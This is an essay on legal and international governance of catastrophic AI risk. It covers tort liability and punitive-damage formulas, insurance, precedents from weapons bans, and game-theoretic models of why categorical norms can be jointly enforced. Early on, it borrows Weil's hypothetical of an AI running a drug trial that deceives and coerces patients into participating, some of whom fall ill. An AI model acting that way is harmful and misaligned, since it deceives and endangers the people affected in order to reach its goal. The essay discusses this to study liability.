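*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk when their AI systems cause smaller, related harms. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts normally reserve these damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either. He would also apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI, so victims would have to prove causation but not carelessness.

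*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's own explanation of the scheme, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The failure is relatively small, but it reveals a system willing to deceive and coerce people to reach its goal. Each patient who sued would receive punitive damages of:

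**S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)**

N is the expected cost of the harms that no court could make the company pay for, judged when it trained or deployed the system. CP is the patient's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss that courts could compensate. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP would be 1 if precautions that halved the injury also halved the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

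Weil supposes that the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, N would be $80 billion. A patient who suffered $1 million of the $100 million in total losses would receive 1 percent of N, or $800 million, in punitive damages if EP equalled EA, and $400 million if EP were half of EA.

An award of 800 times the patient's loss would be very hard to defend in an American court. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional doubt. It adds that smaller harms suitable for such awards may be hard to find, and that the resulting damages would be too noisy a signal to make companies much more careful.

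The sums also depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. If it were one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, N would be $8 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a model could carry out particular catastrophic scenarios and how likely it would be to do so. He acknowledges that this gives only a lower bound on the probability, because a catastrophe might come from a scenario that nobody tested.

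Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, so his formula gives more weight to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability deals poorly with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first, and that it can't make one laboratory pay for pushing its rivals to move faster and take less care.

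Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. By February 2026, his proposal also included compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) talk announcement.

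Nuclear power offers a different precedent. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of the most capable models solely liable for defined catastrophic events, without proof of fault and up to a fixed cap. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would know the most they could lose. The cap is less generous to the industry than it sounds, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay.

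*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they might own jointly. The insurer could charge a reckless developer higher premiums before anyone is harmed, but it would have to set them with no past catastrophes to base them on. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

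## How new rules borrow from old ones

The proposal to make AI developers solely liable for defined catastrophes borrows a rule from the nuclear industry. Campaigners against weapons borrow rules in much the same way. Richard Price used this process, known as grafting, to explain how governments came to reject chemical weapons and, later, landmines.

Armies considered poison a dishonourable weapon long before gas weapons existed. At The Hague in 1899, most of the governments present promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 treated gas as already condemned, and the states that joined it agreed to "extend this prohibition to the use of bacteriological methods of warfare". Hardly anyone had yet used germs as a weapon. The case for banning them rested on their likeness to gas, as the case against gas had rested partly on its likeness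 to poison.

Grafting a new rule onto an old one saves campaigners from having to defend the new rule from scratch. They still have to choose an old rule that people accept, argue that the new case resembles what it covers, and persuade whoever's agreement counts. For a weapon, that usually means the governments that own it or might want it. Those governments can accept the old rule but dispute the resemblance. For example, a general who would never poison a well may not agree that a mine is like poison.

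A new rule can inherit wording, institutions and penalties from an old one. The ban on germ weapons took its wording from the ban on gas. The ban on blinding lasers joined an existing convention that already had member states and regular conferences. In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court agreed to add the use of blinding lasers to the war crimes it can try, which already included the use of poison and gas, although the change binds only countries that accept it. A new rule can also inherit weaknesses. The 1925 protocol banned the use of gas but not its possession, and its ban on germ weapons had the same gap, so states could still stockpile them.

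Most campaigns against weapons appeal to one of two principles in the laws of war. The first, distinction, requires fighters to aim only at soldiers and military targets, which rules out weapons that strike soldiers and civilians alike. The second forbids unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries worse than those needed to put a soldier out of the fight. Researchers compare these campaigns by how each describes the issue, which actors it recruits and which institution it asks for a rule. The campaigns against landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ in all three ways.

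### Landmines

Critics called mines barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in the nineteenth century, but the objection faded. For most of the twentieth century, armies treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary defensive weapons.

Evidence of injury revived the issue of landmines. Doctors and human rights researchers gathered figures from field hospitals showing how many people mines were maiming and in how many countries, and photographs showed individual amputees. Campaigners then appealed to the principle of distinction between soldiers and civilians, since a mine can injure either, even years after a war has ended. They presented civilians as the likeliest victims, although some of the data at the time suggested otherwise. They also compared mines with chemical and nuclear weapons, which kill indiscriminately and can escape their users' control. If mines belonged in the same category,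 limiting their use would not be enough.

Armies replied that they needed mines. Campaigners cited studies finding that mines had little effect on who won a war, and pointed to the cost of clearing fields and caring for survivors. The weapon was fairly easy to define. The treaty covers mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and excludes those meant for vehicles.

More than a thousand organisations joined the campaign to ban landmines, Princess Diana publicised it, and activists published lists of helpful and obstructive governments. The obvious place to negotiate a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. But the CCW works by consensus, and its 1995–96 review conference agreed only to tighter restrictions. Canada then invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW. Only states that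 supported a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States attended but tried to weaken the text. Within fourteen months of Canada's invitation, the other governments had a treaty to sign.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, the review conference that disappointed the landmine campaigners also banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies were already using other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some battlefield lasers could dazzle people or hurt their eyes. China and the United States were developing models meant to injure eyesight. No state has used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict, according to Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015).

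An earlier attempt at a rule on lasers had failed in the 1970s, when diplomats classed them as "future weapons", which seemed much less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on the medical, psychological, technical and legal questions.

Blinding lasers had no casualties to photograph, but everyone can imagine going blind. To argue against the lasers, the Red Cross used pictures of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, describes this tactic as particularly effective. The photographs showed the injury and linked lasers to a weapon that states had outlawed seventy years earlier.

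The main legal argument against blinding lasers was that they caused unnecessary suffering. The experts argued that a laser could destroy an eye instantly, that surgeons could not repair it and that no prosthesis would replace it. They were answering people who thought it kinder to blind a soldier than to kill him. Supporters of a ban also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in war where no treaty covers the case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself or only guides how other rules are read.

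Armies had little to lose by giving up blinding lasers. The Red Cross warned that one would cost no more than a rifle, so terrorists and repressive governments would soon have them, and rich countries would keep their lead for twenty or thirty years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Crootof adds that a dazzler, which blinds people only temporarily, can often serve the same purpose.

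Negotiators still argued over the definition. France and Germany wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding with any weapon, while Britain and the United States wanted to outlaw only weapons built to blind. Negotiators adopted the American version. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but it does not cover blindness that other military lasers cause by accident. An army may therefore use a laser to kill a soldier but not one designed to blind him, a distinction that Crootof calls "morally bizarre". The rule is much narrower than the principle behind it, and the United States, which had opposed a ban, became one of the rule's leading supporters.

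So although states acted before the weapon had victims, they knew what the injury was, which device would cause it and what they were giving up.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision about each one. Academics raised the alarm in the 2000s, Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots formed in 2013. By 2020 the coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. It had experienced staff from the landmine campaign and reused many of that campaign's arguments.

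Those arguments fit autonomous weapons less well, because these weapons leave no characteristic wound. If a drone kills a family, the bodies and the wreckage may look the same whether a pilot or software chose the target. There is also no obvious object to ban, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a missile, a boat or a gun, in degrees, and perhaps by changing only the software. Some missiles have long been able to find and attack radars by themselves. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof wrote that armies were already using autonomous weapons. They were largely disagreeing about which weapons to count as autonomous.

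The coalition first argued from the legal principle of distinction, claiming that a machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, or a wounded soldier from a dangerous one. Relying on this argument was risky because better software would weaken it, and a machine might one day make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. Another argument is that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. This argument would hold even as the technology improved, but it leads to a requirement of "meaningful human control" that no treaty yet contains, so campaigners who rely on it have to establish the rule they are borrowing from as well as the new one.

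Armies also have strong reasons to want these weapons. An autonomous drone can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and it can react faster than any human operator.

### The dispute over the laser precedent

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that the protocol on blinding lasers was a model for banning autonomous weapons in advance. It said both weapons troubled the public conscience, threatened civilians and were likely to spread to people who ignored the law. In both debates, some governments said that existing law was enough. Sweden answered in 1994 that a general principle doesn't settle whether a particular new weapon is legal, so a specific rule is worth having even if the weapon already breaks the principle. Governments also feared that a ban would hold back useful technology. Twenty years after the laser ban, armies still used lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons routinely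 used them to correct eyesight.

The memorandum concedes that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that would not have changed warfare much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. It concludes that this difference makes an early ban more urgent.

Crootof thinks these differences are exactly why the precedent fails. She combined her own study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and listed twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. On her list, a ban has better prospects if the weapon:

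- is ineffective, or armies have another way to do the same job
- is familiar, resembles weapons that states have already regulated and is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies
- is not yet part of any state's forces
- causes superfluous injury or is inherently indiscriminate
- is notorious enough to stir up public campaigns

A ban is also more likely to succeed when governments are committed to it, its scope is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations. Blinding lasers meet many of these conditions. For autonomous weapons, Crootof found that only the public campaign clearly favoured a ban. The other factors were irrelevant, inconclusive or weighed against one. She compared autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which states failed to ban.

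The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about whether a weapon should be banned and the other about whether states will accept a ban. A weapon that could transform war may well deserve a ban more than a blinding laser did, but that same potential will make states less willing to give it up. Crootof has the better argument about what states will accept, though her list is a rough guide. It has no weights, several items overlap, and it comes from a small number of cases. Most states banned anti-personnel mines, even though the mines were already in arsenals all over the world and armies thought them indispensable.

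The laser protocol is also an unusually successful early ban. The other commonly cited example is the 1899 promise not to use gas shells. It covered only projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well.

### Geneva, November 2026

The campaign has since gained many more governments. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is about half the world's countries, well past the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms tend to reach a tipping point. However, being open to talks is a much weaker commitment than adopting a rule.

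The coalition had taken the issue to the CCW, where a single government can block a decision. At the review conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covered the weapons. Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

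The 128 member states settled on "elaborate" instead. On 21 November they asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward and told AFP that the work should establish which weapons international law forbids and which ones states may keep but regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

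Supporters could still negotiate outside the CCW, as the landmine campaign did. They would probably get a treaty, but without several of the countries that build the weapons. The landmine treaty also lacked major powers, yet it still made mines harder to justify, partly because anyone who finds a mine can see what it is. A government would be much harder to shame for a drone strike if it could say that a person had approved the target.

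### Analogues for frontier AI

A ban on frontier AI as a whole would do about as badly on Crootof's list as a ban on autonomous weapons. The models are useful, new and already widely used, and the category has no agreed boundary. But Crootof points out that states may regulate what they will not prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons. People who want rules for frontier AI have proposed modeling them on the rules for nuclear arms, biological weapons, aviation or medicines. None of these sets of rules fits as a whole, but each has parts worth borrowing.

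AI rules that borrow from nuclear arms control would draw on dread of a danger that crosses borders and follow an existing model for international inspection. Most countries have promised not to build the bomb, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their stocks of uranium and plutonium. Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs a scarce material that people can weigh. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since few factories can make them and developers need them in enormous numbers. But the same chips also do harmless work, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. A thief can also copy a trained model like any other file.

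The politics of nuclear weapons and AI also differ. The nuclear bargain let five states keep their weapons for the time being, and a similar deal on AI would suit the leading countries better than those behind. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, although scholars dispute whether a norm or fear of retaliation explains why nobody has used one since.

Biological weapons look closer to AI in one respect, because the laboratory that makes a vaccine can also grow a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore restricts germs and toxins by purpose. States may keep them for peaceful uses, in suitable types and amounts, but not otherwise. That would let a government forbid dangerous work without forbidding the whole science. Someone who uses AI to make a biological weapon already breaks the law in countries that have put the convention into effect.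 Binding bans on AI tend to appear where older law of this kind existed.

But a test of purpose does little about accidents, because developers who lose control of a model will have built it for peaceful reasons. The laser protocol's wording would leave the same gap. A rule against systems "specifically designed" to cause a catastrophe would miss nearly every developer, since nobody designs a general-purpose model to do that. Enforcement is also a concern. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

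Aviation offers working institutions rather than a taboo. A regulator approves each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, independent investigators study crashes, and authorities can ground a whole fleet. Governments could apply much of this to AI companies without first agreeing that the technology is abhorrent. But flying became safe largely because engineers learned from one crash after another, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. That method can't prevent an AI accident that kills millions unless smaller failures of the same kind come first. Aircraft engineers also have a far better understanding of why a wing breaks than AI developers have of why a model behaves as it does.

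The most valuable single rule to borrow would be the one for medicines, that a company must show its product is safe before selling it. The United States adopted that rule in response to visible deaths. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, and Congress required proof of safety the next year.

Drug trials, however, are a poor way to measure very rare disasters. If a trial of *n* patients produces no case of some side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After a trial of 3,000 people with no fatal reactions, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million patients. Running a model millions of times costs much less than enrolling millions of patients, but the calculation applies only if the tests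 resemble the conditions in which a catastrophe would happen, and nobody knows what those conditions are.

A licence to sell would also come too late to address part of the risk from a dangerous model. Unlike a drug sitting in a warehouse, the model could do damage before its release if someone stole it or the developer used it internally.

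## Why shared punishment favours yes-or-no rules

When a government breaks a weapons treaty, other governments have to punish it with sanctions, aid cuts or air strikes, because there is no police force to arrest it. Most would rather not act alone, so they have to reach the same verdict at about the same time.

In 2013 President Obama considered attacking Syria because its government had used chemical weapons. Critics pointed out that he had done little while the same government killed roughly 100,000 civilians. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues defend the distinction he drew in *Why norms are categorical* (2018). They use game theory to argue that governments can jointly enforce a rule against a type of weapon, but will struggle to enforce one against killing too many people.

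The rule against chemical weapons is categorical, meaning that a yes-or-no fact triggers it. A rule against killing more than 1,000 civilians would be a threshold rule, triggered when a quantity passes a set level. The threshold rule follows the harm more closely. A categorical rule can even forbid the less harmful choice. Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or more humane than conventional weapons on Iwo Jima, but the United States did not use it.

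Older game theory shows that people can sustain almost any norm if they punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. On that account, threshold rules should work as well as categorical ones, so the theory doesn't explain why categorical rules are so common.

### Two witnesses

Suppose that the United States and France each gather evidence about a possible massacre in a third country. Each then decides whether to impose sanctions, without consulting the other. Each wants to punish only if the other does. The model gives every outcome a payoff, shown here for one witness with numbers chosen for illustration:

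| | The other punishes | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **This witness punishes** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **This witness abstains** | c = 2 | d = 4 |

Since *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, each witness does best by matching the other. Let *x* be the probability that the other punishes. Punishing then yields *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b* on average, and abstaining yields *xc* + (1 − *x*)*d*. The two are equal when *x* reaches:

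**p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b)**

With the numbers in the table, *p* is 4/6, or 0.67. The United States should therefore punish only if it thinks France is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. The more a country loses by punishing alone, the higher *p* is.

The payoffs do not depend on how many people died. This is a strong assumption, because a government may care more about a large massacre than a small one. It makes sense if the government's main worry is punishing alone.

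### How a threshold unravels

Suppose the two countries have agreed to punish any government that kills more than 1,000 civilians. Each country's estimate can be wrong by up to 100 deaths in either direction, and before making its estimate, neither has reason to think any death toll is more likely than another.

If the American estimate is just above 1,000, the French one is as likely to be below 1,000 as above it. The United States therefore thinks France is 50% likely to punish. Punishing yields 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 and abstaining yields 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the United States does better by abstaining, although under the rule it should punish.

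The same is true of any estimate up to about 1,037, where the chance that France's estimate is above 1,000 reaches two-thirds. France can work this out and has the same reason to hold back, so both countries start punishing only at 1,037. But a country whose estimate is just above 1,037 now faces the same problem that a country just above 1,000 faced before. The threshold therefore rises again, to about 1,073, and the same reasoning keeps raising it until neither country punishes at all.

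If a country loses so little by punishing alone that *p* is below one half, the threshold falls instead, and the countries end up punishing whatever they see. The threshold stays the same only if *p* is exactly one half. Better evidence would shrink the steps but not stop them. If the largest possible error fell from 100 deaths to 10, each step would go from about 37 deaths to about four.

Even if the countries agree to treat every estimate as just "above" or "below", each still knows its own figure and will hesitate when that figure is close to the line.

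Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and a few members tried new ones at random. These populations started with a shared threshold and drifted until everyone either always punished or never did.

The unravelling is less convincing for very large massacres. In the example, the threshold takes about 245 steps to climb from 1,000 deaths to 10,000, and hardly anyone reasons that far ahead. The simulated populations got there by trial and error, but governments face too few massacres to learn that way. The model therefore explains hesitation near a threshold better than inaction when the death toll is far above it.

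### Why a yes-or-no rule can hold

Now suppose the rule forbids chemical weapons, and each country sends its own inspectors to look for residue. The accused government has used chemical weapons in 20% of cases, and each team of inspectors is wrong 5% of the time.

In 10,000 such cases there would be 2,000 breaches and 8,000 false accusations. The American inspectors would report a breach 2,300 times, correctly in 1,900 cases and falsely in 400. In 1,825 of those 2,300 cases the French inspectors would report one too, so an American government that sees evidence of a breach can be 79% confident that France has seen it as well. In the other 7,700 cases the American inspectors would find nothing, and the French would find something in only 475 of them, or about 6%.

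With *p* at 0.67, the United States and France each do better by punishing when their own inspectors find residue and abstaining when they don't. The rule would hold for any *p* between 0.06 and 0.79. The inspectors report either residue or no residue, so no result leaves a country thinking that the other is 50% likely to punish.

The model shows only that such a norm can last once people expect others to follow it. Two countries that each expect the other to do nothing will also keep doing nothing, however clear the evidence is. Someone still has to create the expectation that others will act, a role Finnemore and Sikkink assign to norm entrepreneurs.

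A yes-or-no rule also needs accurate evidence, especially if breaches are rare. If only 1% of accusations were true and each country's inspectors still made mistakes 5% of the time, most reports of a breach would be false alarms. A country that received such a report would think the other only about 19% likely to have received one too, so neither would punish. To restore the norm, each team of inspectors would have to be wrong in fewer than about 1 in 200 cases.

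Categories and quantities differ partly in degree. Hoffman and colleagues considered a harm with ten levels of severity, which witnesses could misjudge by one level. A threshold rule could survive if *p* was between 0.33 and 0.67. With twenty levels and errors of up to two, the range narrowed to between 0.4 and 0.6. A coarse scale can therefore support a threshold rule that a finer scale can't.

Other changes to the model make only one particular threshold workable. If most massacres are of roughly average size, or if punishing a larger massacre brings a larger benefit, both countries may be willing to start punishing at a certain level. But that level depends on how the evidence is distributed and on the payoffs, and it need not be the level at which the harm becomes serious enough to justify punishment.

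The Syrian case was messier than the model. Russia blamed the rebels for the attack, so governments disputed even the yes-or-no question of whether the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. Obama did not strike in 2013, and Syria agreed under pressure to give up its declared chemical stockpile, but it went on killing civilians with conventional bombs.

### Tests of the theory

Hoffman and colleagues accept that categories are common partly because people find them easier to notice, remember and describe. But they doubt that this explains cases like Syria and Iwo Jima, where well-informed officials thought hard about a high-stakes decision. Their own theory also predicts that people will rely on categories more when they punish as a group than when they act for themselves.

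Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues reported two experiments in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a 2022 preprint that appears to be the latest version of the work. For the first, they recruited 501 people in the United States and Canada and showed them five short stories. In one, a government executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders. Each participant read about only one death toll, and a control group read that rumours of executions had proved unfounded.

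The first execution raised participants' ratings of how wrong the government's response was by 1.38 on the researchers' scale, and each further execution changed them by almost exactly zero. The number killed also had no detectable effect on whether participants thought other countries should denounce the government, or on how much they expected a denunciation to deter further killing.

The other stories gave similar results, with some exceptions. Participants proposed about the same community service for a shoplifter whether she had taken something worth $2 or $20, though they thought the larger theft slightly worse. When a country invaded a small island, support for defending the island rose by 1.06 compared with a control story, and then by 0.04 for each additional thousand inhabitants. From one thousand inhabitants to ten thousand, these later increases total about a third of the initial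 rise.

These results probably overstate how little people care about numbers. Someone who reads only about seven executions has no smaller massacre to compare them with, and people may rate even a single execution close to the top of the scale. The range was also narrow, and people who judge one death and ten alike may still judge ten and 100,000 differently.

The second experiment involved 578 people and real money. A player chose between a fair die and one that favoured the player on five of its six sides. The player's partner stood to lose either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants watched as outsiders and could pay to reduce the player's bonus. Others took the partner's place and could pay to leave the game.

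As predicted, the size of the possible loss had a significantly larger effect on what people paid to leave than on what they paid to punish (p = 0.025, a p-value rather than the probability in the model). Whether the player had chosen the unfair die affected both payments. The experiment did not find that size and unfairness differ in this respect, but it was too small to show such a difference. The punishers also acted alone, so the experiment tested a habit that people might have learned from punishing in groups, not coordination itself.

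Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes a more realistic comparison, a survey experiment that varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success in imaginary military strikes. The type of weapon mattered even when the deaths and the chance of success were the same. Respondents objected most to nuclear weapons, then to biological and chemical ones. They also preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed. So people who judge a strike by themselves consider both the type of weapon and the number of deaths, which is compatible with the theory. No one has yet tested whether governments ignore the number of deaths when they have to punish together.

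### What everyone knows that everyone knows

The two witnesses fail to enforce a threshold because each is unsure what the other has seen. They would do much better with common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents who watch an act of vandalism from behind their curtains. All of them know about it, but none knows that the others do, so none can count on support in confronting the vandal.

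Nobody can hold an endless chain of "she knows that he knows" in mind. De Freitas and colleagues propose that people instead infer the whole chain from the fact that an event was public. They showed participants videos in which, for example, two security guards saw a coffee spill. When the guards could see each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that it was reasonable to attribute to them a belief with eighteen layers of "knows that", compared with 17.5% when the guards were hidden from each other.

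In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, participants imagined being hunters who could catch large prey only if their partner also turned up. They were more willing to risk the hunt after a public smoke signal than after a series of private messages.

People can coordinate without perfect common knowledge. *Beyond unison*, a paper on how musicians keep together, cites formal work showing that near-certainty at every level (about the fact, about what others believe, and so on) supports about the same behaviour. A televised announcement can be enough, even if a few people miss it.

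The effect of publicity may also be smaller than the theory implies. Economists have tested related models called global games, in which people must coordinate using uncertain information about some quantity. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) quotes one test that found "only small differences in behavior" between groups with common information and groups with private information. Those games differ from punishment because the payoffs depend on the quantity itself. Still, the result suggests that people may not respond to small doubts about each other as sharply as the theory requires.

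### How thresholds survive

Threshold rules are everywhere in ordinary life, from speed limits to the legal voting age. The model allows for them under several conditions.

Shared punishment can enforce a numerical threshold when everybody sees the same measurement. Officials who check a birth certificate will agree on whether someone is eighteen. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a custom among Harvard students of wearing flip-flops only when a large public thermometer reads at least 95 degrees. The custom could last because every student sees the same number and knows that the others do. France and the United States could similarly enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all the estimates together at the United Nations. Ordinary diplomatic contact may not be enough, because a government that wants the other to join it in acting, or wants to avoid acting itself, has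 a reason to distort its figures.

Witnesses can also commit in advance to punish. If two countries could bind themselves to impose sanctions whenever their own estimate passed 1,000, neither could hold back at 1,010. But such a promise is hard to make binding, because each country would still want to break it when the time came.

Thresholds also work when a punisher can act alone. A bank can refuse loans above whatever level of risk it chooses, regardless of what other banks do. The US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company whose pollution exceeds a limit, even if no other agency joins in. This is why legislators can put many numerical limits in domestic law, while the few weapons bans that states have agreed on mostly prohibit a type of weapon.

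### Courts and agencies as public signals

A court can help people punish wrongdoing together even if it can't enforce its own judgments. In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast imagine two buyers who deal with the same seller. The seller will stop cheating only if both buyers boycott him, but they disagree about what counts as cheating. An institution that publicly classifies his conduct as wrongful or acceptable lets them act together. Each buyer follows the rulings because she expects the other to, as long as they match her own view often enough to be worth supporting.

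For this to work, the rulings must be public and clear, and the institution must apply its reasoning consistently, so that people can predict what it will condemn. Medieval Iceland had something like this arrangement. Its courts gave judgments but had no executive to carry them out, so the winning party and its allies had to enforce them.

In the massacre example, a tribunal would hear the competing estimates and announce whether the government had killed more than 1,000 civilians. The true number might remain uncertain, but everyone would know the ruling. This turns a threshold rule into a categorical one, under which countries punish whoever the tribunal condemns. Suppose the tribunal finds that the government killed more than 1,000, while the United States estimates only 990 but is 95% sure that France will act on the ruling. Punishing then has an expected payoff of 3.8, compared with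 2.1 for abstaining, so the United States punishes even though it disagrees with the ruling.

A ruling can't create willingness to punish where there is none. An ally of the accused government may prefer to abstain whatever others do, in which case its payoffs don't fit the model. Governments that expect an unwelcome finding also have a reason to stop the institution from reporting. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, after the investigators had blamed the Syrian government. The following year, the international chemical weapons watchdog's member states gave it the power to assign blame, by a majority vote that Russia couldn't veto.

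### The cost of rigid rules

People might also want rigid rules because they can't tell good excuses from bad ones. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) begins with an Oxford college that once asked people, on a lawn sign, to keep off the grass "unless you have a good reason". Someone rushing to hospital could cut across, but anyone merely in a hurry could also use the exception as an excuse.

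In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a shared project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Contributing normally lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5 and raises others' by 0.75. A fifth of the time, hardship raises the contributor's loss to 2, and the group as a whole would be better off if she didn't contribute. Observers see whether she contributed, but sometimes mistake laziness for hardship. Under a flexible norm they forgive anyone who seems to have had a good excuse, while under a rigid norm they distrust everyone who didn't contribute.

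People in the model differ in patience, a number from 0 to 1 for how much they value future rewards relative to present ones. Suppose false excuses succeed 40% of the time. With the values used in the paper's charts, people contribute in normal times under the flexible norm only if their patience is at least 0.42, compared with 0.25 under the rigid norm. The rigid norm therefore leads people between those thresholds to contribute when they would otherwise make excuses. But it also leads people with patience above 0.67 to contribute during real hardship, at a net loss of 1.25 each time.

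Lie-Panis and colleagues conclude that flexible rules are more efficient where people trust each other, and that rigid rules can preserve cooperation where trust is weak. If people are impatient enough, neither kind works. This is a theoretical result with no new data, and the model leaves out coordination between punishers. Even a single judge would have trouble with excuses, so this argument for yes-or-no rules differs from the one Hoffman and colleagues give.

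If the law allowed chemical weapons whenever they were more humane than explosives, any government that used them would claim that they were, and other governments would have to judge the claim from incomplete evidence. A flat ban avoids this argument, but it also forbids some uses that might be more humane. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use it on crowds.

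The ban on chemical weapons also does little to prevent killing by other means. Hoffman and colleagues accept that chemical weapons are a poor proxy for civilian deaths, but think the norm still prevents some of those deaths. A proxy rule like this forbids something easy to check in place of a danger that is hard to check. It is worth having only if offenders can't easily cause the same harm another way.

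### Joint punishment and frontier AI

Governments that wanted to restrain a reckless AI developer abroad would often need each other's help, because a country that refused to buy the company's services or sell it chips would lose business to any country that kept trading. A rule against building a model that is "too dangerous" would be a threshold rule. Nobody knows where that danger begins, and governments would have to apply the rule using private, uncertain estimates. Two national testing institutes could examine the same model and reach different conclusions, and each government would hesitate if its own result was close to the threshold.

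A rule against releasing a model without an outside safety test is easier for governments to enforce together, because they can usually tell whether a test took place. It covers less of the danger, since a developer could pass a weak test. A limit on computing power would still be a threshold rule, though engineers can measure computing power more easily than danger.

Even a yes-or-no rule would need reliable evidence if breaches were rare. If a government believed that most reports of secret training runs were false alarms, it would not expect others to act on one. An international body that investigated such reports and published its findings could solve part of this problem, but only if developers and their governments let its inspectors in. A rigid rule, such as a flat ban on models that can help design viruses, would also stop some work on vaccines, and the countries that gave up that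 work would want to know that their rivals had done the same.

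## How groups act when the danger point is unknown

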